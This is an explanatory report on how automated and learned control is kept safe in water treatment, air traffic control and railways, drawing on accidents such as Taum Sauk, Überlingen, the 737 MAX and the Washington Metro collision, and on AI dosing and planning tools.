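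Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006) explain in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* why the reservoir's level readings were too low. The sensors measured water pressure from inside pipes that ran down the reservoir wall. Workers had not anchored the pipes firmly, because bolts would have pierced a new waterproof liner. The pipes came loose and pulled the sensors upwards, so there was less water above them and they read about 4 feet (1.2 metres) too low. The controller averaged two sensors, but this did not help because both had moved. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several components fail because of a shared flaw.

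An operator stopped the last pump by hand just before the automatic stop was due, but he was relying on the same false reading, which showed the water about a metre below the lowest part of the wall when it was already flowing over. Separate backup probes should have stopped the pumps when water touched them. But the upper probe was about 20 centimetres higher than the lowest part of the wall, and both probes had to stay wet for a minute before they would stop the pumps.

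The evening before the breach, the water-level reading stayed flat for about 12 minutes while two pumps added enough water to raise the level by 2 feet. A simple program that compared the pumping with the reading could have raised an alarm. Staff had also known since early October that the pipes had moved. They had lowered the automatic stop by 2 feet to compensate, but the error grew beyond 2 feet. Water Power Magazine reports that the staff of Missouri's utility regulator called the breach "entirely avoidable".

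### Oldsmar, Florida, in 2021

On 5 February 2021, an operator at the Oldsmar water plant saw the sodium hydroxide setting change from 100 to 11,000 parts per million and changed it back. In the first official account, *21-015 Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar's Water Treatment Plant* (2021), the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office blamed an unknown person who had entered the system remotely for three to five minutes. The city manager, Al Braithwaite, said that alarms for the water's acidity (pH) would have alerted staff in time anyway, according to ASCE's *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021). Officials also said the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers, KPBS (2021) reported.

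Two years later Braithwaite called it a "non-event" and said the employee who reported the change had probably caused it. He claimed the FBI had concluded that no attack happened. The FBI was more cautious in its statement to CyberScoop, published in *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?*, saying it could not confirm that a targeted intrusion had started the incident. The FBI also said it had found no evidence of a cyberattack, according to Bay News 9's *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023). Water-ISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, had suggested early on that an authorised user might have meant to enter 110 or 111 and failed to delete the old zeros.

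Staff error now seems at least as likely as an attack, but the sheriff's case was still open in 2023. The software accepted a setting 110 times the normal one. It should have rejected that setting whether it came from an employee's mistake, an intruder (perhaps one using AI) or a machine-learning controller.

### Limits that do not depend on the controller

A hard limit is a value that the equipment will not exceed, whatever the controller calculates and whoever gives the command. The plant in the dosing example could cap its chlorine at 3 mg/L, so the mistyped 20 would have no effect. The size of the dosing pump can also limit the dose. Adding sodium hydroxide at 11,000 parts per million to 100 cubic metres of water an hour would take 1.1 tonnes of it an hour, which a pump built for the normal 10 kilograms an hour could not deliver.

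Pump size only crudely limits the chlorine concentration, which also depends on the water flow. A pump that can deliver at most 300 grams of chlorine an hour can produce 3 mg/L at full flow, but 12 mg/L at night if the flow drops to a quarter. The maximum dosing rate therefore has to fall with the flow, and dosing has to stop when the water stops flowing.

A faulty sensor can make a controller and its alarm fail together if both use the same reading. Suppose the target chlorine residual is 0.8 mg/L, and a dirty sensor sticks at 0.6. The controller keeps adding chlorine, and the real level rises past 4 mg/L, but the alarm stays silent because it also receives 0.6. A cap on the dose still works because it doesn't use the chlorine sensor. A second sensor also helps, as long as it doesn't share the first one's pipe or power supply and isn't fouled by the same dirt.

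A cap on the chlorine dose can also cause harm. At Walkerton, the water needed far more chlorine than usual, and a cap might have stopped a controller from adding it. If the dose has reached its cap and the residual is still too low, either the sensor is broken or the water is contaminated, and in both cases the plant should stop sending that water out.

To keep pressure safe, engineers can limit how quickly a pump's drive changes speed. They can also fit relief valves that a spring holds shut until the pressure is too high. The spring needs no sensor or software, so a bad reading cannot disable the valve.

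### Which plants let learned software set the dose?

Drayton Valley, a town in Alberta, lets a reinforcement-learning agent set the coagulant dose at its drinking-water plant. The agent changes the dose without approval, within limits that operators manage, according to RL Core's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent*. The company reports that chemical costs fell by 13% and that the average time to respond to changes in the water dropped from 12 hours to one. Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations* reports that the plant used 13% less chemicals and wasted 15% less water on backwashing. The local outlet Big West Country reported a 75% cut in chemicals, which conflicts with both accounts.

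Amii's *ISL Adapt* explains that before the town used the software on its customers' water, an earlier pilot sent all the water the software treated into the sewer. Coagulant was also a sensible place to begin, because the water is still filtered and chlorinated afterward.

In June 2026 RLCore launched a wider product, RLTune, and claimed savings of 15 to 25% in chemicals and energy at its live sites. RLTune can adjust doses, pumps and air blowers by itself, and operators can take over at any time. In WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, the company's chief executive said he didn't think the world was ready for completely autonomous AI. As an example, he said operators would know about an American football game and the agent would not.

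South Korea has automated water treatment on a larger scale. K-water, the state water company, completed a pilot of autonomous operation at its Hwaseong plant in April 2022 and planned to extend it to 43 plants by the end of 2024, according to K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant*. The American Water Works Association reported after a visit that the software at Hwaseong controls inlet valves, chemical dosing and filtration. A summary by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government describes human involvement in the chemical dosing as minimal. According to K-water slides published by the Korea Green Growth Trust Fund (2025), operators who dose by hand take more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in water quality.

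K-Water's system cut chemical use by 19% and power use by 10%, according to an award citation in Aquatech's *K-Water teams up with OpenAI for water management*. The city of Daejeon scheduled its own automatic coagulant system for full operation in May 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*. Asia Business Daily's *Stable Water Quality Management and Energy Savings* reports that a trial at a wastewater plant in Guri cut chemical use by 14% and blower air volume by 28%.

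There is less evidence for learned control of chlorine, which is usually the last barrier before water reaches the customer. *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026) describes controllers trained to do this, but only for simulated networks. Cognizant's *Smarter Chlorination* (2026) explains that researchers cannot experiment on a live network, where a small mistake may have delayed effects far away. The Water Research Foundation plans a full-scale test of learned disinfection control, but in wastewater, according to Water Online's *Carollo Engineers To Lead Full-Scale Application Of Machine Learning*.

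Most of the published results come from vendors or operators and measure savings rather than safety. Neither RLCore nor K-water appears to have published how often the software reached its limits, or what it did when a sensor failed. The savings may come partly from reducing a safety margin. Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants* reports that operators often add extra disinfectant to be sure of meeting their permits. Software rewarded for using less will tend to remove the extra, so its limits need to include a minimum dose as well as a maximum.

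Old records are another weak point. RLTune usually starts by learning from a year or two of a plant's data. *GVFs in the Real World* (2023), which tested learned predictions at a real drinking-water plant, describes such data as noisy and often incomplete. The data can also be false, as at Walkerton, where a model trained on the logs would have learned from two decades of invented chlorine readings.

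## What do machines decide in air traffic control?

In normal traffic, people still decide where airliners fly. Software mostly forecasts congestion, warns of conflicts and carries data, while controllers give the instructions that keep aircraft apart. The main exception comes in about the last half minute before a possible collision, when onboard equipment chooses an escape manoeuvre and the pilots have to fly it.

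| Layer | Time available | Who or what decides | What software contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow planning | Hours, sometimes days | Traffic managers, together with airlines | Forecasts of traffic and weather, suggested routes and departure times |
| Separation | Minutes | The controller responsible for that block of airspace | A picture of the traffic, predicted conflicts, alarms |
| Collision avoidance | Seconds | Equipment on the aircraft | The choice between climbing and descending, which the pilots carry out |

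Flow planning keeps controllers from getting more aircraft than they can handle. If a sector (one controller team's block of airspace) can take 40 aircraft an hour but 50 are forecast for 5 p.m., traffic managers can hold some flights on the ground or route them around the sector. Supervisors can also split the sector between two teams. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that supervisors decide whether to split a sector themselves, using information scattered across several platforms.

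Controllers keep the aircraft apart. At cruising altitude, the usual minimum is 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Two airliners flying towards each other at 480 knots close at 16 nautical miles a minute, so they would cover those 5 miles in 19 seconds. A controller who spots the conflict when they are 80 miles apart has a little under five minutes to turn one of them. Many centres also have a short-term conflict alert, which typically warns the controller a minute or two ahead, but the controller decides what instruction to give.

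### How TCAS picks a manoeuvre

If the controller misses the conflict, the last defence is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners worldwide have to carry. It doesn't depend on the ground. About once a second, it sends a radio query to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. The delay of the reply gives the distance, and successive distances give the closing speed. TCAS then estimates:

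time to closest approach = distance / closing speed

TCAS, the collision avoidance system on aircraft, estimates how soon two aircraft could meet by dividing the distance between them by their closing speed. For aircraft 8 nautical miles apart and closing at 16 nautical miles a minute, the result is 30 seconds. When this time falls below one limit, TCAS points out the other aircraft to the pilots. If it falls below a shorter limit, between 15 and 35 seconds depending on altitude, and the aircraft are also too close vertically, TCAS tells the pilots what to do. It has extra rules for aircraft that converge slowly, because they can be very near each other while the calculated time is still long.

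To choose a direction, TCAS projects what would happen if its own aircraft climbed or descended. It assumes that the pilots take 5 seconds to react and then climb or descend at about 1,500 feet a minute. With 25 seconds left, that adds about 500 feet of vertical separation. The units on the two aircraft coordinate by radio, so that if one advises a climb, the other advises a descent.

Formally, this is only advice, the lowest of the four degrees of independence. But international rules oblige pilots to follow it unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, so the machine effectively makes the decision. On some Airbus models, including the A380, the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre, though the pilots can disconnect it.

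### How ACAS X computes its advice in advance

Engineers wrote TCAS's rules by hand and adjusted them over decades. The rules were hard to change because a new rule for one kind of encounter could spoil the advice in another. MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed a successor, ACAS X, for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control. For ACAS X, engineers describe the problem and a computer works out the best advice for every situation before the aircraft flies.

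The description is a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choices whose results depend partly on chance. What happens next depends only on the present state and the chosen action. In simplified form, it has four parts:

- **States:** the vertical gap, each aircraft's rate of climb or descent, the time until they pass close to each other horizontally, and any advice already in force.
- **Actions:** give no advice, tell the pilots not to climb or not to descend, tell them to climb or descend, or tell them to do so faster.
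- **Probabilities:** how likely each next state is, given that pilots may react late and the other aircraft may change course.
- **Costs:** a very large one for a near collision (within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically), and small ones for giving advice, strengthening it or reversing it.

The best action in each state is the one with the lowest total:

expected cost = cost of the action now + sum of (probability of each next state × lowest expected cost from that state)

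The cost of a state depends on the states that follow it, so the computer starts at the moment the aircraft pass and works backwards. This method is called dynamic programming.

In a toy version with invented numbers, two aircraft are at the same altitude, and time moves in 10-second steps. Without advice, there is a 50% chance in each step that the vertical gap stays the same, a 25% chance that it grows by 200 feet, and a 25% chance that it shrinks by 200 feet. When the aircraft are at the same altitude, a change in either direction opens a 200-foot gap. If the system advises a climb, there is an 80% chance that the gap grows by 200 feet and a 20% chance that it stays the same because the pilots react late. The system loses 1,000 points for a near collision and 20 points for each step of advice.

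With 10 seconds left, the penalty for waiting is 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 points, and the penalty for climbing is 20 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 220. The computer stores "climb, 220". If the aircraft were already 200 feet apart, climbing would also be best, with a penalty of 20. The computer then uses both results to calculate the penalties with 20 seconds left, which are 0.5 × 220 + 0.5 × 20 = 120 for waiting and 20 + 0.2 × 220 + 0.8 × 20 = 80 for climbing.

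| Time left | Same altitude: wait | Same altitude: climb | Best choice | Lowest cost if 200 feet apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 500 | 220 | Climb | 20 |
| 20 seconds | 120 | 80 | Climb | 24 |
| 30 seconds | 52 | 55 | Wait | not needed here |

At 30 seconds it is slightly better to wait, because the aircraft may drift apart on their own and there is still time to act if they don't. If the designers set the penalty for giving advice at 10 points instead of 20, climbing would be the best choice at 30 seconds. People therefore still decide how many unnecessary alarms to accept for a given reduction in risk, but they do it by setting penalties instead of writing rules.

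The real table has millions of entries. In flight, ACAS X looks up its situation in the table. Because its measurements are uncertain, it considers several states the aircraft might be in and weights the table's values for each state by how likely that state is. The table comes from a model that engineers wrote and doesn't change in use, so ACAS X isn't a learned system in the usual sense. Researchers have also compressed such tables for drones into neural networks, which creates the separate problem of verifying the networks mathematically.

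In its developers' simulations, which were based on recorded air traffic, ACAS X produced fewer near collisions and fewer unnecessary alerts than TCAS. Near collisions fell by about half in some comparisons, though the figure varies with the version of ACAS X and the encounters tested. These results depend on how closely the simulated pilots and aircraft resemble real ones. Pilots who ignore the system's advice, or do the opposite, can undo much of the benefit.

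### Überlingen, 2002: two opposite instructions

That happened on the night of 1 July 2002, when a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board died. The German accident investigators, the BFU, published their report in 2004.

Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet in airspace that a controller in Zurich was managing. He noticed the conflict late, and 43 seconds before the collision he told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The controller, who couldn't see the TCAS instructions on his screen, repeated his own. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller's instruction and the 757's crew followed the one from TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

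Either instruction could have worked if both crews had followed the same source, whether the controller or TCAS. The BFU found that the rules on what pilots should do in such a conflict were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now clearly give TCAS priority over the controller. Engineers also changed TCAS so that it reverses its advice more readily when the other aircraft moves the wrong way.

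The investigators also looked at why the controller had acted so late. He was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice that his employer had tolerated for years. Maintenance had disabled the main telephone system and the visual conflict alert on his screen, and the backup telephone line had a fault. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the aircraft converging but couldn't reach him by phone. Any comparison between the machine's decision and the controller's should take into account that he was working without several of the machines he normally relied on.

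### The Boeing 737 MAX: one sensor moves the tail

TCAS leaves the controls to the pilots on most aircraft, but on the original Boeing 737 MAX, rule-based software called MCAS moved the tail's horizontal stabiliser by itself. MCAS was meant to push the nose down in certain steep manoeuvres. It used only one of the aircraft's two sensors for measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

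On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the angle-of-attack sensor feeding MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down as if the aircraft were close to stalling. The pilots used their electric trim switches to bring the nose back up, but about five seconds after they stopped, MCAS could push again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a faulty reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed, killing 157 people.

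The Indonesian investigators' final report in 2019 listed nine contributing factors, including the reliance on one sensor, Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, and the absence of MCAS from the pilots' manuals. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to an unwanted MCAS movement, but not to the many other warnings that a bad sensor would set off at the same time. Ethiopian investigators later blamed an electrical fault for the sensor failure on the second aircraft, while the NTSB thought a bird had probably hit the sensor. Either failure could lead to a crash because the software didn't check the reading against a second sensor.

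Boeing's revised MCAS compares the readings from both sensors and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time it detects a steep angle, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. Comparing sensors works when one breaks, but it would not have helped at the Taum Sauk reservoir, where the water-level sensors had moved together and gave nearly the same wrong reading.

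### Why the UK's backup failed too

On 28 August 2023, a flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris stopped the UK's automatic flight-plan processing. The route contained two waypoints with the same code, one in Normandy and one in North Dakota. Software at NATS, the company that runs most of the UK's air traffic control, mixed them up and couldn't identify which part of the route crossed British airspace. It shut down to avoid passing wrong data to controllers.

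The backup then took over, read the same flight plan with the same software and also shut down. All this took less than 20 seconds. Controllers still had about four hours of stored flight plans, and staff could enter new ones by hand, but much more slowly. NATS therefore limited the number of flights, disrupting more than 700,000 passengers' journeys. An independent review for the Civil Aviation Authority, the UK regulator, published its final report in 2024.

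The shutdown protected controllers from bad data, but the software could have set aside the one plan it couldn't read and processed the others. A second identical computer protects against broken hardware but does little against an input the program can't handle, because the same input can stop both computers. This is a common-cause failure.

American controllers have had similar trouble. In January 2023, the FAA lost the system that sends safety notices to pilots and halted departures for about 90 minutes. Technicians had switched to the backup, but it was reading the same damaged data, according to an unnamed person cited in Fortune's *FAA says computer failure that grounded thousands of flights was caused by* (2023). In September 2025, a telecommunications failure in Dallas stopped flights for about five hours. An American Airlines executive said that cuts in two fibre-optic cables had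 affected both the primary and secondary data paths, according to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*. The FAA said that its contractor L3Harris had not made sure the backups worked.

### The US ground stop of 13 November 2026

A much larger failure hit the FAA's communications network on 13 November 2026. At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, radar feeds and radio links became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that control high-altitude traffic over the United States. The problem also spread to several facilities that handle aircraft near airports. The FAA halted departures across the country until 8:15 p.m. Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, although Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) notes that the ground stop did not directly cause all of them.

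About 3,500 aircraft were already in the air, and all landed safely. Controllers and pilots brought them down using the radio frequencies and radar feeds that had kept working, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. A ground stop is only a partial safe state. It keeps new aircraft from entering the system, but controllers still have to guide the ones already flying with whatever equipment still works.

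The flood of data was about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. It came from a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where L3Harris was installing a router, and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. MeriTalk reported that technicians had replaced equipment at Amarillo about three weeks earlier. The network stabilized after L3Harris blocked both sites.

On 1 December, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress the findings of a preliminary analysis, which the agency was still evaluating. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes his account. A technician had failed to install the router on 21 October. When he returned on 13 November, he didn't know that the main fibre-optic line had a fault, which kept the router from configuring itself properly. Bedford said the technician "ultimately forced it through",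 setting off a flood of signals on a backup copper line that spread through the network.

The companies describe the cause differently. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre, and said it had asked the manufacturer for a software change. According to the Wall Street Journal's *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*, Cisco, whose routers were overwhelmed by the data, wrote in a report that L3Harris had put Juniper routers in the wrong part of the network with a broadcasting feature switched on. Juniper's owner said its device had worked as L3Harris configured it. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the two makes could work together and asked his department's inspector general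 to investigate L3Harris.

All three companies have a commercial interest in the answer, so it makes sense to wait for the inspector general. But the accounts conflict less than they appear to, because a faulty line, a forced installation and a broadcasting feature in the wrong place could all have contributed to the same flood.

Slow detection also prolonged the failure. Cisco's report said L3Harris was late to notice the instability, and hours passed before an FAA employee helped trace it to El Dorado, according to the Journal. In a similar outage in 2009, a system that should have warned engineers about overloaded routers had failed, much as the alarm program did in Ohio in 2003.

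The FAA had extended a new AI planning tool called SMART to the whole country three days before the ground stop, so people asked whether AI was responsible. In a statement that Halldale published, the FAA said the outage was unrelated to SMART, which it called a data aggregator that does not feed the air traffic control system. The New Republic's *Trump Demands More Money to Fix Flight Issues* reports more broadly that the FAA said AI was not to blame. The FAA's statement rules out only SMART, not all other software in the network. Still, no public account of the failure includes a learned system, and the steps Bedford described don't require one.

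The New Republic also quotes the airline analyst Robert Mann, who found it "just not plausible" that one router could take down a national network. His doubt was reasonable in the first days after the outage, but later accounts resolve much of it. They describe how the new equipment flooded older routers elsewhere with traffic, and how a second site with similar equipment added more.

### AI in control rooms in 2025 and 2026

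SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) works in the flow-planning layer. The company Air Space Intelligence built it under a 12-year, $875 million contract. SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, airline schedules and staffing, and predicts where traffic will exceed capacity. According to Davis (2026) in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, it uses predictive machine learning, not generative AI. It began limited operations around Washington on 21 September 2026 and reached all 22 high-altitude centres on 10 November.

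A team near Washington sends SMART's recommendations to the FAA's command centre, which passes them on to control facilities, according to WTVF's *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*. FAA staff review every recommendation, and local managers can reject scheduling suggestions, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool*. The FAA's own summary, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, adds that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. SMART can therefore update its forecasts without a controller, but it can't delay a flight or change its route on its own.

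The FAA says that the Washington trial helped reroute 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes each. The sample is small, comes from the agency that bought the system, and measures delay rather than safety. House Democrats asked for an official audit in October because frontline staff had apparently received limited training and had little say in SMART's development. They also worried that it might "hallucinate safety-critical information". Hallucination is mainly a problem with language models, but a predictive model can still assign high confidence to a wrong forecast. If it underestimated a storm, managers might send too many flights towards one sector, and the controllers there would have to sort out the traffic under pressure.

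Europe may go further and automate the decision of when to split or merge sectors. Mussi and colleagues describe a proposed system that would monitor traffic and either recommend a plan or carry it out automatically. Without a supervisor's approval, the automatic version would change how much traffic each controller handles, but it wouldn't tell any aircraft where to fly.

Digital towers replace the view from a tower window with cameras and screens, sometimes in another city. Sweden opened the first remote tower in 2015, and controllers about 70 miles away have run London City Airport's traffic this way since 2021. The FAA has activated its first digital towers in Florida and Alaska, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics. Software can label aircraft on the screen or draw attention to movement on a runway, but the controller still gives permission to land or take off. A wrong label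 could mislead a controller who has no window to check.

Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, is trying to automate the controller's job. It began in 2021, aiming to build AI that could control a section of airspace in live trials. The researchers built a digital twin, a simulation of British airspace based on real traffic data, in which AI agents issue headings, speeds and altitudes to simulated aircraft. The researchers test the agents on exercises like those trainee controllers must pass.

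Inside the simulation, the agents can act without approval, but published work doesn't appear to show them controlling real aircraft. A live trial could begin in shadow mode, in which an agent receives live traffic data and chooses instructions that nobody transmits, while a human controller handles the flights. This would show where the agent's instructions differ from the controller's, but not how the traffic would have developed if pilots had followed the agent's. The tests would also need to include radar and radio failures, because on 13 November 2026 controllers had to keep aircraft apart while both were cutting out.

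## Why can trains run without drivers?

Trains can run without drivers because the rails fix where they go and signalling equipment already controls when each train may move. That equipment follows rules that engineers wrote, and it normally stops the trains when there is a fault. Machine learning becomes necessary mainly on open lines, where people, animals and vehicles can get onto the track without the signalling detecting them.

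Railways describe automation in five grades, from 0 to 4, defined by an international standard (latest edition IEC, 2025). The table below follows a scheme from *Safety Aspects in Unattended Train Operation* (Senk, 2025) that is based on a related European standard.

| Grade | Keeps trains apart | Accelerates and brakes | Watches the track | Supervises the doors | Handles emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
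| 0: on sight | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1: manual with protection | System | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 2: semi-automatic | System | System | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 3: driverless | System | System | System | Staff on board | Staff on board |
| 4: unattended | System | System | System | System | System |

*Automated metros*, a guide from the international public transport association UITP, classes a tram in street traffic as grade 0 of automation. A grade 4 train has no staff on board, though people in a control centre still watch the line. Even a grade 4 metro can run entirely on written rules.

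### How signalling keeps trains apart

Track circuits are a common way to detect trains. A transmitter sends an electrical signal through the rails of one section of track, and a receiver at the other end holds a relay up as long as the signal arrives. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails, so the signal no longer reaches the receiver, the relay drops, and the section counts as occupied. The relay also drops if a wire breaks or the power fails, so most faults make an empty section look occupied, which delays trains but doesn't endanger them.

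Interlocking is logic that prevents conflicting routes. Where two lines merge at a set of points (the movable rails that guide a train from one track to another), the interlocking lets a train from the left-hand line through only if the points are locked in the right position, the track beyond is empty, and no train from the right-hand line has permission to use the junction. If a dispatcher requests both routes, the interlocking allows only one. Engineers can check the full list of conflicts before a station opens.

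Once the route is locked, the train receives a movement authority, which is permission to travel as far as a certain point. A computer on board works out the highest speed from which the train could still stop there:

highest safe speed = √(2 × deceleration × distance left)

With 500 metres left and a deceleration of 0.7 m/s², the limit is about 26 m/s, or 95 km/h. If the train goes faster, the computer applies the brakes, whatever the driver or the automatic driving software is doing. Real systems add margins for slopes, slippery rails and slow brakes. Engineers usually build these functions to safety integrity level 4, the strictest of four grades for how rarely a safety function may fail.

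The same physics shows why a driver's eyesight can't do this job. At 160 km/h, or 44.4 metres per second, the train needs:

stopping distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration) = 44.4² / (2 × 0.7) ≈ 1,400 metres

Stopping takes just over a minute. A driver who first saw another train 400 metres ahead and braked instantly would still hit it at about 135 km/h. At such speeds safety depends on signalling, which has to start slowing the train long before the driver could see any danger.

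### Washington, 2009: a stopped train disappears

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. According to the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), a track circuit had failed to detect the stopped train. The circuit's electronics produced a stray signal that reached the receiver through the equipment rack instead of the rails. The signal resembled a genuine one, so the relay stayed energized and the section appeared empty.

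Stopping by default then contributed to the accident. On this line, a track circuit sent speed commands only when it detected a train, and a train that received no command had to stop. The undetected train therefore stopped inside the faulty section. The train behind it, which was running automatically with an operator on board, had also stopped, but then received a command to go at 55 mph (89 km/h) and accelerated.

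The circuit had failed to detect almost every train in the five days since a crew replaced one of its components. Those trains had coasted into the next section, where the system detected them again. The train in the accident had been slowing behind another one, and it stopped completely inside the faulty section.

The operator of the second train could have seen part of the stopped train from about 360 metres away. That was probably far enough to stop, but the speed command indicated that the track ahead was clear. She had a full view only from 143 metres. The NTSB calculated that if she had braked at that moment, the trains would still have collided at 24 mph, or at 44 mph if she had braked three seconds later. Investigators found her emergency brake button pressed.

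Metro had a warning in 2005, when a similar fault nearly caused two collisions. Operators prevented them by stopping when they saw the train ahead. Metro's engineers then introduced a better test, which checked detection in the middle of a section as well as at the end, but none of the technicians investigators interviewed in 2009 knew about this test. The control centre's computer also raised an alarm whenever a circuit seemed to miss a train, but it raised about 3,000 a week. Metro classed these alarms as minor, and the computer deleted each one after a minute if nobody responded.

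After the accident, Metro's operators drove the trains by hand for more than 15 years. Automatic driving returned on the Red Line in December 2024 and on the other lines in 2025.

### Wenzhou, 2011: a green light in a storm

Two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in eastern China on 23 July 2011, killing 40 people and injuring 172 (Han 2012, citing the official inquiry). A fuse in the signalling equipment had failed during a lightning storm. The equipment then showed a false green signal and apparently stopped detecting trains on one section, according to Railway Gazette.

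The faulty signalling stopped train D3115 there. Its driver tried to override the automatic protection but couldn't reach the dispatcher by radio. The dispatcher, who was handling at least ten trains, saw an empty track on his display and let train D301 proceed. After more than seven minutes, D3115 started moving and reappeared on the display when it entered the next section. D301 hit it less than a minute later. D301's driver had braked on seeing the other train, but too late, according to SHINE's *Green light that signaled disaster for bullet trains*.

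The inquiry blamed design flaws in the equipment, poor management and a poor emergency response. Han adds that the developer had no formal team for this model and that the railway ministry allowed it to be installed before it had been sufficiently tested.

In both accidents, the equipment stopped a train that it couldn't detect and then treated the track as empty. It would be safer to assume that a train is still there if it disappears from one section without appearing in the next. Washington's signalling couldn't work this way, because it calculated speed commands without using any record of where trains had been. If detection failed for 30 seconds, the control-centre software even deleted the train from the display without an alarm. Its designers had added this feature to remove the many "ghost trains" that faulty circuits created.

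People can also switch off the protection after it has safely stopped a train. In March 2010, the automatic brakes halted a Japanese underground train just after it left a station. The dispatcher had the driver switch the protection off and continue, but nobody put the required substitute procedure in place. The driver had to make an emergency stop about 60 metres from another train, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *重大インシデント調査事例*.

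Newer signalling can still have design errors. Hong Kong's metro is replacing fixed sections with a system in which trains and trackside computers communicate continuously. Hong Kong Legislative Council's *2019年3月18日港鐵荃灣綫新信號系統測試事故* describes how two trains collided near Central station in March 2019 during an overnight test of the new system. Investigators traced the collision to a software error that left a backup computer running with incomplete interlocking logic, because it lacked the data on conflicting routes at that spot.

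### How safe are driverless metros?

Fully automatic metros have run since 1981. By the end of 2023, 60 cities had at least one such line, with a total length of 2,279 kilometres, or 11% of the world's metro length, according to UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025). Their length had grown by 75% in three years. Riyadh has since opened a 176-kilometre driverless network, the longest in the world according to Gulf News' *World's top 15 longest driverless Metros*.

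No passenger appears to have died in a collision between trains on these lines in more than 40 years of service. That is a strong record, but there have been serious accidents. In Osaka in 1993, a driverless train failed to stop at the end of the line, injuring more than 200 people. In Yokohama in 2019, a train set off in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring 14. A broken wire had prevented the command to reverse from reaching the motors, so they kept their previous direction setting. A safer design would have prevented the train from moving without a valid direction command.

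In 2021, an empty train collided with a passenger train on a driverless line in Kuala Lumpur, injuring more than 200 people. Staff were driving the empty train manually after a fault. Staff on driverless lines get little practice at driving, and they may have to take over just when the normal protection is unavailable.

Automation doesn't explain the whole safety record, because driverless lines also tend to be newer and better sealed off than other metros. An older UITP report found that 85% of stations on automated lines had platform screen doors, according to International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025*. Community of Metros' *Metro Automation* says the highest risk to metro passengers comes when they enter the track area, which screen doors largely prevent. Screen doors would probably make lines with drivers safer too. The doors can also be dangerous.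 In January 2022, an elderly passenger died on Shanghai's driverless Line 15 after getting caught between the train and the platform doors.

### Seeing obstacles on open lines

An open main line has level crossings, fallen trees, animals and trespassers. Track circuits detect none of them, so a driverless train needs another way to look ahead. Engineers can't easily write rules that recognise a person in any clothing, light and weather, but a neural network can learn to do so from labelled images. Researchers usually combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

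A train's long stopping distance makes it difficult for a camera to detect a person in time. If a camera has 4,000 pixels across a 60-degree view, a person half a metre wide and 1,400 metres away appears little more than one pixel wide. A lens with a 10-degree view raises that to about eight pixels, but then the train needs other cameras for nearby objects and curves. Hills can also block the view of any camera on the train.

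False alarms also matter, because each one can stop a train. A detector that checks ten images a second for 18 hours a day examines 648,000 images. If it wrongly reports an obstacle in one image out of a million, each train will make about two unnecessary stops every three days, and a fleet of 300 trains will make almost 200 stops a day. Requiring ten detections in a row before braking would remove many false alarms, but at 160 km/h the train would travel another 44 metres in the second this takes. The train would also still stop for a shadow that looks like a person in all ten images.

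It is also unclear how good the detector has to be. A driver at 160 km/h usually can't stop in time for a person on the track, but can sound the horn, brake to reduce the speed of impact and warn other trains. Software that only matched a driver would still hit people. Requiring it to always stop in time would mean running trains much more slowly or fencing the line.

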